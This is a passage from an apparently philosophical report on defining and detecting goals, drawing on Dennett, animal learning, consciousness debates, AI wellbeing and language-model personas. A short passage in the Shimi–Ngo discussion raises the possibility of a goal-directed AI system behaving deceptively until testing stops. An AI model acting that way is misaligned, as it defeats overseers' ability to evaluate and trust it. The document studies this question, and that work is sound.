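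In this world the physical rule is short and perfectly accurate, so the intentional stance makes prediction less work but doesn't provide a shorter rule. Its predictions can also be wrong, because the chess program may play badly, or stray cells may drift in and break it.

This is a good answer to the charge of fiction, but Dennett's test can show only that a goal hypothesis has picked up a real pattern, not that the pattern is a goal. Saying that a pendulum "comes to rest at the lowest point" also shortens the record of its movements, so the pendulum shows a real pattern too. The test compares a description with a bare list of the data, which is an even weaker baseline than elementary physics.

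Dennett also accepts that two different patterns can be real in the same data. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret Ella's beliefs and desires differently, and each bets on what she will do. Brown is right on some occasions and Jones on others, both do much better than chance, and neither can find a way to improve. Dennett thinks such interpretations can differ more than the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales do, which was Davidson's comparison, because they lead to different predictions. Yet he thinks no deeper fact makes one of them right. On the predictive definition, two goals can likewise have equal overall scores but lead to different predictions about what Ella will order for dinner.

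### Reasons as causes

Davidson is also the philosopher most associated with the view that beliefs and desires produce our actions. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the debate, reports that in 1963 many philosophers were convinced that reasons couldn't be causes. They thought that someone who said "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" was not giving a cause of his kneeling. Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, published that year, did most to overturn this consensus.

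*Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a set of university notes on the paper, gives the example of a man who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar. He turns on the light intentionally but doesn't alert the burglar intentionally, because he doesn't know that he will. The difference lies in his beliefs and desires. Davidson held that the beliefs and favourable attitudes that make sense of an action also cause it. According to the notes, his main argument was that there is no real alternative to this view.

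An alternative is hard to find because people can have a reason for doing something and do it for another reason. Suppose Salmon, who went to the grocery for pasta, also liked talking to a friend who worked there. Either desire would predict the trip. We could find out more by seeing whether he goes when the pasta has sold out, or when the friend is away. But if he would go in either case, he has both goals on every trip under the predictive definition, whereas a causal theorist can say that today he went for the pasta.

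Dennett thinks that beliefs have causal power, so the disagreement with him is narrower than it looks. In his example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The sign's meaning to the people who read it predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does. For Dennett, finding a pattern that we can test by changing things in this way is enough to show a causal power.

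Dennett disagrees with those who think that each belief must also be a separate item in the head. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for example, held that beliefs are like sentences written in a language of thought in the brain. Davidson did not go that far, and Dennett considers Davidson's view closer to his own because both find the pattern of belief by interpreting what people do.

Dennett uses the bars of dots to show how behaviour could be orderly without an inner copy of that order. One program draws perfect bars and then adds noise, which is how Fodor pictures the mind. Another scatters black dots most thickly around five lines. It then randomly picks narrow vertical strips, each three dots high, and turns all the dots in a strip the colour of the majority. Sharp edges gradually appear, although no step in the program draws an edge. In the same way, an animal's steady pursuit of food could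 come from many small processes, none of which contains the goal.

### A planner and a lookup table

Suppose one version of the cleaning robot contains a planner, which takes a map of the eight-by-eight floor and works out the shortest route to the dock. Another version contains only a table that lists the planner's next move for each position of robot and dock, so the two robots always move in the same way on this floor. If the floor is empty, the table needs 64 × 63 = 4,032 entries. If any of the other 62 squares may hold a box, it needs an entry for each arrangement of boxes as well, which makes 4,032 × 2⁶², or about 2 × 10²² entries.

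The classic version of this case concerns intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block defines psychologism as the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could have the same actual and potential behaviour, yet only one of them be intelligent. Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a store of every sensible conversation of a certain length.

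A philosopher who extends this view to goals will say that only the planner has a goal. Each entry in the table causes one move, and no single state causes different moves in different places, as a desire to reach the dock would. Whoever filled in the table used the goal to choose the moves, but the table only stores them. On the constitutive reading of the predictive definition, however, the robots have the same goal.

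Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, took the constitutive side in an online discussion, arguing that two systems that always behave alike are equally goal-directed, even if one contains a big lookup table and the other a little person. He wanted to know whether goal-directed systems are dangerous, which depends on what they do. He thought inner structure matters because nobody can watch a system in every situation, so we often have to look inside to find out how it would behave.

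Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. He compared having a goal to being angry. Anger helps us predict whether someone will throw a punch, but he thought we would struggle to define it by behaviour, because people can be angry without showing it or pretend to be angry. He also doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that behaved identically without doing basically the same thinking. He thought reasoning from extreme cases such as an infinite table, which is possible in theory, would mislead us about real systems.

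His other example was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go by searching through possible games. One of its neural networks can play well without any search. It would be hard to tell the full program from the network alone by looking at their games, but knowing which one is playing helps us predict what it will do in positions we haven't seen it face.

Shimi could accept the AlphaGo example, since it uses inner structure as a guide to behaviour. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, a later clarification, he wrote that he was not a behaviourist. He was happy to ascribe beliefs and desires, and thought that checking whether a system had a goal probably required knowledge of its structure. But he added that even a structural definition would have to pick out structures that make a system behave in a certain way. When a reader objected that a goal-directed system could imitate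 any behaviour for a while to deceive people, Shimi answered that it would eventually have to pursue its goal to achieve it. That answer is enough for a definition that covers all of a system's behaviour, but it doesn't help an observer who stops testing while the system is still being deceptive.

Ngo's doubt about lookup tables is well founded. Our table has about 2 × 10²² entries for one small room, and each additional square that might hold a box at least doubles that number. The table also has no entry for a nine-by-nine floor, where a planner would still work with a larger map. Any table that someone could build would therefore behave differently from the planner in some situations, and the predictive definition could tell the two apart by their behaviour there.

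A supporter of the constitutive reading should accept that the table robot on the eight-by-eight floor has the goal of reaching its dock. This is less strange than it sounds, because the single line "it takes the shortest route to the dock" replaces a table too long to read through.

The size of such tables is also the best reason to expect representations in real animals. Dennett points out that when engineers make a system ten per cent more capable, its insides often become orders of magnitude more complicated. The brain is finite, compact and fast, so it must represent the world in some efficient way that it can extend to new cases. He thinks some version of Fodor's language of thought is probably correct, mainly because nobody has come up with a detailed alternative, but he insists that this is an empirical bet. An animal that reaches its target in many different situations probably represents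 something, even if the definition of a goal doesn't require it to.

### When rats stop wanting the food

The planner and the table would respond alike to every test of behaviour. Goals and habits often look alike too, but a well-chosen test can tell them apart. The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the standard test in 1981.

Researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind for free. They then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, so that they came to dislike it. For some rats this was the food they had earned by pressing, and for others it was the free food. When the researchers gave the lever back, pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats that disliked the food they had earned pressed the lever less than the others.

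All the rats had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference in pressing. No food arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't learn then that pressing brought something unpleasant. Pressing the lever had never made them ill, either. To press less, they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing brought these pellets, and that these pellets were now unpleasant.

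While the food was still good, every hypothesis predicted the same behaviour. Only the test separates them.

| What the observer supposes | Food still good | Lever food now disliked | Free food now disliked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rat presses to get food it likes | Presses | Presses less | Keeps pressing |
| The rat presses out of habit when it sees the lever | Presses | Keeps pressing | Keeps pressing |

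Adams later found that rats trained for much longer kept pressing the lever even after they had come to dislike the food. Lever pressing can therefore begin as a way of getting food and become a habit without any visible change in everyday behaviour.

Under the predictive definition, an observer can mistake a habit for a goal. An observer who thinks the rat's goal is simply to get "these pellets" will expect it to keep pressing the lever after the food has become unpleasant. A rat pressing out of habit does this, so it seems more determined to get pellets than a rat that stops. The observer can avoid the mistake by also offering the pellets for free. If the rat refuses them but still presses the lever, the goal of getting pellets predicts the pressing but not the refusal, while a habit is consistent with both.

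According to Okasha, Dickinson later set out two criteria for goal-directed action. The action must be sensitive to whether the animal currently wants the outcome, which experimenters test by devaluing the food. It must also be sensitive to whether the action still causes the outcome. For example, if an experimenter arranges for a different action to bring the food, the animal must be able to learn this. Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria.

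Okasha finds the second criterion too strict because an animal might act from something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn which actions cause which results. The criterion closely resembles Kenton and colleagues' slippery ice test, and both have the drawback of ruling out goals in competent systems that can't learn.

Both criteria can be tested without looking inside the rat, so the predictive definition can use them in conditions where a goal and a habit would lead to different behaviour. Dickinson draws a stronger conclusion, that the rat represents the outcome and its causal link to the lever. This is the most natural explanation of how rats combine two separate lessons, but it is still an inference. A rat controlled by a big enough lookup table, with an entry for every history of training and illness, would also stop pressing the lever. Okasha doubts that anyone will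 find fully explicit behavioural criteria for mental representation, because the link between behaviour and representation is too indirect.

### Looking for goals inside

Okasha describes one way an inner goal could work, much like cruise control. The system compares a state that represents the target with how things are, and acts to reduce the difference. This need not involve conscious thought, and whether goals require experience is a separate issue. He prefers such an account to a purely behavioural one partly because it explains how an animal can have a goal it never reaches, as when a salmon's home stream has dried up. He also thinks people's behaviour is often too erratic for persistence and plasticity to explain why we count it as goal-directed.

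Researchers have looked for such states in brains and in artificial networks. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a 2024 study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, which found a biological correlate of goal-directed behaviour in mice. Rajcic and Søgaard summarise the study as showing that the mice learn a general structure for the task, and that at each step their brains encode how far they have progressed towards the goal. They conclude that mice needn't represent a goal explicitly to reach it.

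That conclusion goes further than the finding, because finding cells that track progress doesn't rule out other cells that represent the destination. A progress signal shows that the brain keeps track of more than the next movement, and it may well be enough to guide a mouse through a familiar task. But progress is always towards some endpoint, which another part of the mouse or its surroundings must determine. The study is better evidence that an inner goal may not look like a stored picture of the cheese.

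Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, defined goal-directedness by behaviour and tried to detect it in artificial systems with a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups. Suppose someone picks a policy either completely at random or by inventing a random reward function and finding a policy that does well on it. A policy is more goal-directed the more likely the second method is to produce it, relative to the first. If both methods are used equally often and a classifier gives an 80% probability that a policy came from the second, the policy's score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

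They first tried this in small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was that policies made for a reward stayed where they were less often. They also compared "sparse" rewards, which apply to only a few states, with "dense" ones, because they reasoned that a system has to look further ahead when rewards are rare.

Xu and Rivera then extended the idea to Llama-2-7B, a language model. They trained some copies on mathematics problems with an error signal from every token, or piece of text (a dense signal), and others with a signal from just one random token per sequence (a sparse signal). A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart from their activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. It could also sort copies trained on a different set of problems, and it placed copies trained on ten tokens between the two groups. Xu and Rivera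 report an accuracy of over 70% for the dense signal. When a model had been trained with a sparse signal by another method, a classifier labelled it as sparse about 66% of the time, a result they call tentative.

These results show that training leaves traces in a network's activations, but not that those traces are goals, because the researchers labelled each copy by how they trained it and not by what it pursues. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no independent way to check which systems are goal-directed, and that their classifiers may be detecting side effects of training.

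In one check of their classifiers, Xu and Rivera took policies for a simple game in which a taxi delivers passengers, and changed 70 to 80 actions in each so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera suggest that the check may have relied on the wrong idea of coherence. But assuming that a taxi wants to deliver its passenger is much less helpful for predicting its behaviour when it drives in circles, so a measure of goal-directedness towards delivery should have rated the damaged policies lower.

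Rajcic and Søgaard tried to read a network's task directly from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting artificial data points into two groups. They then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task a network had learned, but neither a simple linear classifier nor a more flexible one did better than chance. They argue that a goal has no unique pattern in a network's weights, because many different arrangements of weights can achieve the same goal.

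This is weak evidence about goals. The networks sorted points and did not act on anything, so they had no target state of the kind a mouse or a robot has. Two kinds of classifier failed to find a pattern in the raw weights, but Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the failure could be due to the classifiers they chose. An easier way to identify a network's task would be to give it points from both tasks and see which it sorts correctly.

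The argument about different arrangements is stronger than the experiment, and it fits the predictive definition. Two mice could both be after cheese even if their brains achieved this differently, just as two brokers can place the same order with different movements. This would be impossible if the goal were one particular arrangement in the brain. A representational theory can avoid the problem by defining the inner goal by its function.

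An experimenter could check whether a state does that job by changing it. If someone turns a cruise control's setting from 65 to 60, the car slows down and then holds the new speed on hills and in headwinds. If changing one pattern of activity in a mouse made it seek bread instead of cheese, by whatever route was open, that pattern would be a good candidate for a represented goal. A classifier that only reads activations can't show that a state does this job, because a state can be correlated with what a system is about to do without helping to cause it.

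## Does having a goal require consciousness?

The predictive definition of a goal doesn't mention phenomenal consciousness, which is philosophers' term for there being something it is like to be a particular person or thing. A driver who decides to slow down is usually aware of deciding, and there is something it is like to be that driver. A cruise control also slows the car when someone turns it down from 65 to 60, but there is presumably nothing it is like to be a cruise control.

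People who think that goals and consciousness are connected may be making different claims. Some may mean that consciousness is part of the concept of a goal, as having been married is part of the concept of a widow. Others may think that the concept doesn't settle the question but that only conscious systems really have goals, much as only H₂O is really water, even though that isn't part of the meaning of the word "water". A much weaker claim is that consciousness helps some systems pursue their goals flexibly.

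The weaker claim is compatible with the predictive definition, because eyesight also helps animals pursue goals and nobody thinks that having a goal requires eyes. If either of the stronger claims were true, the constitutive reading would be false, but the evidential reading could still be true.

### A car with or without a driver

In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's account of purpose, which left out minds. One of his objections was that their definition of behaviour was too broad. If any change in a thing relative to its surroundings counts as behaviour, a still object is behaving whenever other things move around it. In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the earlier paper.

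*The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, quotes an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, in which a car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls, rather than a human driver, guided it. They held that we must be able to recognise a purpose from the act itself, not from "any speculation on the structure and nature of the acting object" (quoted in Nahas, 2025, *Organisms as Agents*).

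The cyberneticians didn't think the designer's aims settled the matter either. *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról* (Rózsahegyi, 1969), a Hungarian study of their idea of an inner goal, gives some of their examples. The goal of a mechanical dog that chases a rabbit is the rabbit, and a light-sensitive machine can have the goal of avoiding light as easily as the goal of finding it. Rózsahegyi objects that we can't explain why a machine has one goal rather than the other without mentioning the people who built it. That is true, but it concerns how the machine came to have its goal. We can find out which goal it has by switching on a lamp and seeing whether the machine moves towards the light or away from it.

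Rosenblueth and Wiener's account was too broad because it judged purpose by the act alone. Nahas reports that they revised their classification in 1950 to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle. A compass needle has no better claim to a goal than a pendulum, but their account had no baseline predictor to exclude it.

Rosenblueth and Wiener also complained that Taylor hadn't explained what he meant by a purpose. Taylor admitted this and proposed that an agent behaves purposefully if it desires something that hasn't happened yet, believes that a certain way of behaving will bring it about, and behaves in that way. On this account, a torpedo has no purposes because it desires nothing.

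This account requires a mind, but less consciousness than we might expect. Taylor allowed that an agent may have a desire without feeling it and a belief without thinking about it. If a chair collapses under a man, Taylor would say that the man had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. The dispute was therefore about whether purpose requires a mental state, and showing that this state must be conscious would take a further argument.

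Taylor did make one point in favour of requiring consciousness, which is that people can know their purposes without watching their own behaviour. A driver who means to run someone down knows it before the car has moved. A defender of the constitutive reading could reply that the driver knows what he is disposed to do, just as someone sitting on a bus can know that she is able to swim. But it remains unclear how the driver knows this, and the predictive definition doesn't help explain it.

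Under the predictive definition, whether the mechanically controlled car and the human-driven car have the same goal depends on more than one chase. If the man ducks into a shop, a mechanical system may lose him and stop, while a human driver may park round the corner and wait. A driver who only wants to frighten the man will brake at the last moment. The two cars have the same goal only if they would behave alike in all such cases. If they would, Taylor's objection would be about something that no chase could reveal.

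This dispute predates cybernetics. Nahas describes how the psychologist Edward Tolman at first identified an animal's purpose with its behaviour, and criticised his colleague William McDougall for merely inferring the purpose from the behaviour. In this report's terms, Tolman held the constitutive reading and McDougall the evidential one. Tolman's student Zing-Yang Kuo then accused him of making the same inference as McDougall. Tolman conceded this in the 1920s, but insisted that the purposes he inferred were still objective and that he wasn't defining them by how they feel.

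### Which comes first, goals or desires?

In a 1976 book, also called *Teleology*, Andrew Woodfield gave the best-developed version of the claim about concepts. He held that our core idea of a goal is the idea of something a person wants, as that person conceives of it. On this view, a missile has a goal only in an extended sense, because something inside it plays roughly the role that wanting plays in a person.

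Even if Woodfield is right about the core idea, it doesn't include consciousness. A student who wants to become a doctor still wants this while she is fast asleep. To conclude that having a goal requires consciousness, we would need to add the premise that only conscious beings can have desires. The origin of a concept also doesn't determine everything it applies to. People presumably first understood heat as something they could feel, but a thermometer can measure the heat of an object that nobody touches.

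Bennett reverses Woodfield's order, expecting a theory of belief and desire to be nested inside a broader theory of goals. Belief and desire apply strongly to people and apes and less strongly to monkeys, while simpler animals have only weaker analogues. If we need the concept of a goal to explain desire, then defining goals as objects of desire is circular. Bennett's order suits the predictive definition, which lets us attribute a goal to an animal before deciding whether it has beliefs.

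In *Consciousness, Explanatory Inversion, and Cognitive Science* (1990), John Searle argued that a state is mental only if it is conscious or could in principle become so. He called this the "connection principle". His argument starts from the claim that a person always wants something under some aspect, which he called aspectual shape. For example, someone who has never heard of H₂O can want water without wanting H₂O, even though they are the same stuff. Searle argued that no facts about neurons or behaviour fully determine the aspect under which she wants it. In his view, a desire consists only of neurons while it is unconscious, so it can have an aspect only because those neurons could produce a conscious thought that has one.

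When we say that a lawn is thirsty, we speak as if it had a mind. A hormone makes a plant's leaves turn to the sun, and plants whose leaves turned were more likely to survive. Searle thought that many explanations in cognitive science are mistaken in the same way as saying that the plant turns its leaves because it wants to survive.

Searle's problem is a version of one that Rajcic and Søgaard raised, which is whether a mouse wants cheese, any food or an end to its hunger. Behaviour can settle more of these questions than Searle's argument suggests. It can distinguish wanting water from wanting H₂O, for example, because a thirsty person who knows no chemistry will take a bottle labelled "water" and leave one labelled "H₂O". Some questions will remain however many tests we do, but conscious experience probably wouldn't answer them either, since nothing in the feeling of thirst distinguishes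 wanting water from wanting to stop being thirsty.

Much also depends on what "in principle" means. Suppose a brain injury permanently prevents someone from becoming aware of a resentment that still shapes how he treats his brother. If the resentment could still have become conscious in principle, because it would have done so without the injury, we need to know which other changes to a brain we may imagine. If we may imagine any change at all, almost any brain process could count as one that could become conscious in principle.

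Even if Searle is right, his principle shows only that a being must be capable of consciousness to have genuine desires. For the same to be true of goals, every goal would have to be the object of a genuine desire. Under the predictive definition, a system can have a goal without genuinely desiring anything.

### Two artificial organisms

Searle's argument is about people, whose minds we already believe in. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) approaches the question with animats, simulated organisms so simple that we can list all their parts. Each animat is controlled by a small network of on-off elements, with two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden elements in between. Blocks fall towards the animat one at a time, drifting left or right, and it can move one step sideways at each update. Its task is to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. The networks began with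 no connections.

Albantakis describes 50 populations of animats that evolved separately for 60,000 generations. Animats that caught and avoided the right blocks were more likely to reproduce. In 13 populations, the animats evolved to do the task perfectly, and six of these 13 had evolved networks with feedback loops. She compares two perfect animats in detail. In one, signals run only from the sensors towards the motors. In the other, the two hidden elements also affect each other.

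To tell the two networks apart, Albantakis uses integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness. Its main measure, Φ (phi), is roughly the information a system would lose if it were divided at its weakest point. If signals only run forwards, some part of the system is unaffected by the rest, so Φ is zero. The two hidden elements that affect each other have a Φ above zero, so Albantakis counts them as a single entity with its own boundary. She calls the other network "a cascade of switches", and any boundary drawn around it would be arbitrary. She concludes that to know whether goals mean anything to a system, we should examine what the system is rather than what it does.

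The predictive definition can't draw this distinction. If we assume that an animat aims to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, we can predict the fate of every block equally well whether or not its network has a loop. The two kinds of animat may move differently, so a measure that scores each movement might give them different scores, but that would be because of their strategies, not the loop. Albantakis accepts that a network without loops could in principle perform any task, given enough elements and time. So an observer can't be sure from behaviour alone that a network has a loop.

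It isn't even clear that the definition gives either animat a goal. In a network with two sensors, two hidden elements and two motors, the hidden elements and motors can respond only to the sensors and hidden elements. Those four elements have 16 possible combinations of on and off, so a table with at most 64 yes-or-no entries describes everything the network does. Bennett would probably say that neither animat has a goal, because the table predicts each movement, while the goal predicts only which blocks the animat will catch. But the table is hard to discover by watching the animat. Albantakis remarks that it is notoriously difficult to reduce an animat's behaviour to a simple mechanical description from the outside, so for most observers the goal is the better predictor.

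Albantakis's own verdict also has a gap. Only the two hidden elements form an integrated entity, because nothing in the network affects the sensors and the motors affect nothing in it. But these two elements can't catch a block by themselves. If anything here has the goal of catching small blocks, it is the whole animat, which isn't integrated. She also calculates that the pair has at most three mechanisms, which could at best register something like "same" or "different", and nothing about blocks. She says that animats are a long way from having goals of their own.

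A system can also be highly integrated without having a goal, as a large grid of simple logic gates would be. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large enough grid would have a higher Φ than a human brain, even if it did nothing of interest. Tononi accepted this consequence.

Still, Albantakis has identified an assumption in the predictive definition. It starts with a system that an observer has already marked off from its surroundings, and assumes that this system is a single thing that can have a goal. We can't determine whether that is true by scoring the system's behaviour.

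If integration is related to consciousness, her results also bear on whether consciousness is useful. Loops gave no clear advantage in the easy task, since about half of the successful populations had none. In a harder task, catching sizes 3 and 6 while avoiding 4 and 5, the animats needed more memory and evolved more integrated networks. Albantakis explains that when resources are limited, an integrated network can do the same job with fewer elements and connections. That is a good reason to expect integration in animals that evolved in complicated surroundings, but it doesn't make integration a condition for having goals.

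### Trying without knowing it

Psychologists have looked for goals that people pursue without being aware of them. In *The Automated Will* (2001), John Bargh and colleagues gave students a word-search puzzle. For some students the hidden words included "win", "succeed" and "strive", and for the others they were neutral words such as "carpet". This technique, called priming, is meant to influence what people do next without their noticing. All the students then worked on further puzzles, in which those who had seen the achievement words found 26 words on average and the others found 21.5.

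Reading "succeed" might bring related ideas to mind without giving anyone a goal, so Bargh and colleagues also tested for persistence. Students made words out of Scrabble tiles, and a voice on an intercom told them when to stop. A hidden camera showed that 57% of the primed students carried on after the signal, compared with 22% of the others. In another experiment, the researchers interrupted a word task and let the students choose between returning to it and doing something more enjoyable. The primed students returned to it about twice as often as the others.

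Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts reviewed this kind of work in *The Unconscious Will* (2010). They proposed that a goal can start to guide behaviour without awareness if something brings an outcome to mind and the person associates that outcome with something good. In an experiment Aarts and Custers published with Hans Marien in 2008, words about physical effort flashed on a screen too briefly for people to notice. For some people, these came with visible positive words such as "good". When told to squeeze a handgrip, people shown the effort words started sooner than people who were not, but only those who had also seen positive words squeezed harder.

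The evidence has become less convincing since then. In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues repeated the word-search experiment with 98 people and found no effect, with the averages differing slightly in the opposite direction. They also found no effect in a second attempt with 66 people and a five-minute delay, which Bargh and colleagues had found to strengthen the effect. They didn't repeat the Scrabble experiment.

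In 2016, Evan Weingarten and colleagues combined 133 studies of how words that people come across incidentally affect their behaviour. The average effect was about a third of a standard deviation, and it was larger when people valued the goal. An experiment with two groups of 49 people would probably miss an effect of that size. The failed replications are therefore compatible with a small effect, but they cast doubt on the large differences that Bargh and colleagues reported. The average may be too high if researchers left unsuccessful studies unpublished, although Weingarten and colleagues found little sign of this.

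Even if all these experiments were sound, they would show less than their titles suggest. The students were awake, knew they were doing a puzzle and had agreed to do it. Most had presumably been aware of wanting to do well at something before. They just didn't notice that a list of words had made them want it more at that moment. Searle could accept all of this, because a student's wish to do well could easily become conscious. Taylor could accept it too, since he didn't require anyone to feel a desire. The experiments are evidence only against the view that someone must be aware of a goal while pursuing it. They don't show whether a system that is never conscious of anything could have a goal.

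The methods are more interesting for the predictive definition than the results, because anyone who studies unconscious goals has to identify them by behaviour. Bargh and colleagues couldn't ask the students about a goal they weren't aware of, so they had to infer it from what the students did after the stop signal or an interruption.

### Tasting before valuing

Dickinson and his fellow psychologist Bernard Balleine have proposed a specific function for consciousness. Dickinson had tested whether rats stop working for food they have come to dislike. The two found that a rat made ill by the food only once presses the lever less in this test only if it has tasted the food again beforehand. Otherwise it keeps pressing as before.

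Dickinson has compared this with an experience he had on holiday in Sicily. He had taken a liking to watermelon, and he ate some on a day when he later drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he went out to find more watermelon, and he didn't discover that it disgusted him until he tasted it. He had already developed an aversion to watermelon, but it didn't affect his plans until he felt the disgust.

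Dickinson and Balleine suggest that feelings have this function in general. An animal's body reacts to food in ways that its planning can't use directly. When the reaction produces a pleasant or unpleasant experience, the animal can attach a value to the food and act on it later. In a further experiment, rats received an anti-nausea drug before tasting the food again, and the food then lost less of its value.

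This claim about how rats and people work is plausible, but the drug experiment supports it less than it seems to. The drug presumably blocks the body's nausea signals, and with them whatever the rat feels, so we can't tell whether the rat's planning needed the feeling or only the signal. A program that learns by trial and error also uses a number to revise the values it gives to outcomes, and we don't have to suppose that the program feels anything when it does.

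If Dickinson and Balleine are right, consciousness helps rats change their goals when their needs change. A rat that had never felt anything might then keep pressing a lever for food that had made it ill. It would still have a goal under the predictive definition. Rats that have become ill after eating a food, but haven't yet tasted it again, behave in roughly this way, and we can predict what they will do by supposing that they are after food they used to like.

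### Desires without experience

The strongest claim for goals without consciousness is that even full desires don't require it. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend this claim for language agents, which are programs that combine a language model, a system that produces text, with written records of what the agent has observed, plans and wants. Their main examples are agents in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One agent's initial description included the aim of giving a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into its plans.

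Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask what the main theories of desire imply about such an agent. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker held that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The agent seems to have this disposition towards the party. Dennett's theory gives the same result, since all those conversations have little in common besides the party. Even Fodor's theory, which requires an inner sentence that can cause behaviour, seems to fit, because the agent's aim is a sentence in a file that affects what it does, written in English, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call its language of thought.

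Theories that make feeling part of desire don't fit the predictive definition of goals. On the hedonic theory, to desire a party is to be disposed to feel pleasure when the party seems to be happening. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has a milder view about belief, on which dispositions to have certain experiences are one of several parts of a typical belief. A system that had only the other parts would be a borderline case of belief.

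Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give two arguments against making experience a requirement for desire. The first is that we can conceive of someone who acts purely out of duty and takes no pleasure in it, yet still seems to want to do what is right. This is a good objection to the hedonic theory, but the dutiful person is conscious, so it doesn't show that a being with no experience at all could have desires. The second argument is stronger. If advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether their kind of brain could produce consciousness. This suggests that consciousness isn't part of our concept of desire. It doesn't prove that desires can exist without consciousness, because we can also know that a glass contains water while still wondering whether water is H₂O.

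Their conclusion that desires don't require consciousness therefore depends, as they recognise, on one of the more popular theories of desire being right. Anyone who accepts that conclusion has no reason left to think that goals require consciousness, since goals in the predictive sense require less than desires do. Someone who holds the hedonic theory can still accept the predictive definition and say that an unconscious system can have goals but can't want anything.

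### Goals and suffering

We can't use the predictive definition to determine which systems can suffer. When a window is broken and the boiler can't keep up, a thermostat fails to reach its target temperature while the cold lasts. By this definition, the thermostat has an unmet goal, but it would be absurd to infer that it is miserable, because suffering depends on how things feel to the system.

Whether a more complicated system could suffer depends partly on what pleasure and pain are. According to phenomenal theories, a pleasant experience feels a certain way, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that language agents feel anything like this. According to attitudinal theories, an experience is pleasant because the person having it wants it or is pleased by it. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder holds that pleasure represents an increase in how far one's desires are satisfied overall. On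 this view, a system can have pleasure only if it can track its own desires, which a thermostat cannot do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that programmers could easily add this ability to a language agent by having it judge, after each action, how far the action had served its aims. Someone who holds a phenomenal theory would reply that such an agent still feels nothing.

Things might also go badly for a system that can't suffer. On desire-satisfaction theories of wellbeing, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, whether or not they feel it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the example of someone whose desires come true while she is in an unconscious sleep. On waking, she might naturally say that her life had improved overnight. They reject the view that only conscious beings can have wellbeing.

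Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also imagine a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Giving it a single experience, a blank white visual field that never changes, seems to make no difference to whether its achievements and satisfied desires are good for it. They conclude that consciousness is not a separate condition for wellbeing. A critic could agree that the white field is irrelevant but say that wellbeing requires particular conscious experiences, such as caring whether one's projects succeed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a similar proposal, that only special kinds of desire and knowledge count towards wellbeing, and find it ad hoc.

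Even on a desire-satisfaction theory, having a goal in the predictive sense may not be enough for wellbeing. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees that is off, though he isn't hoping to hear anything. We could predict his behaviour very well by assuming his goal is to keep radios on, but it is hard to see how another radio playing would do him any good. Chris Heathwood, who defends a desire-satisfaction theory, therefore counts only desires for things that genuinely attract us. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might count as genuinely attracted to an action when it reasons its way to that action from its basic aims. If so, genuine attraction could also occur without consciousness.

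A person can also suffer without showing any goal. Occasionally a patient wakes up during an operation while a drug still paralyses her muscles. She may be in terrible pain and desperate for the surgeon to stop, but she can't do anything about it, so her MEG for ending the operation is zero.

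## Do language models have goals by this test?

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People tell it what to do in a prompt, such as "book me a flight to Lisbon". To turn a model into an agent, programmers add software that runs it repeatedly, carries out the actions specified in its output and gives it the results.

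We can often predict what a language model agent will do by supposing that it is trying to do what its prompt asks. But the same model will try to book a flight if one prompt asks for that and cancel it if the next prompt does, and it will play different characters on request. So it is less clear than with a mouse whether the goal belongs to the model, the character it is playing, the prompt, or the whole system of model, prompt and software.

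### Whose goal is it?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that when we talk to a chatbot, we are mostly dealing with a character. On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and further training selects and refines one of them, a helpful Assistant. Talking to a chatbot is then roughly like talking to someone in a story the model is writing. The paper leaves open whether there is also some agency outside the Assistant.

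Models sometimes keep track of the difference between themselves and the part they are playing. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B said while playing a part, "I am a large language model, but I'm also an engineer". But when researchers pushed the model's activations away from those typical of the Assistant, it sometimes denied being a language model.

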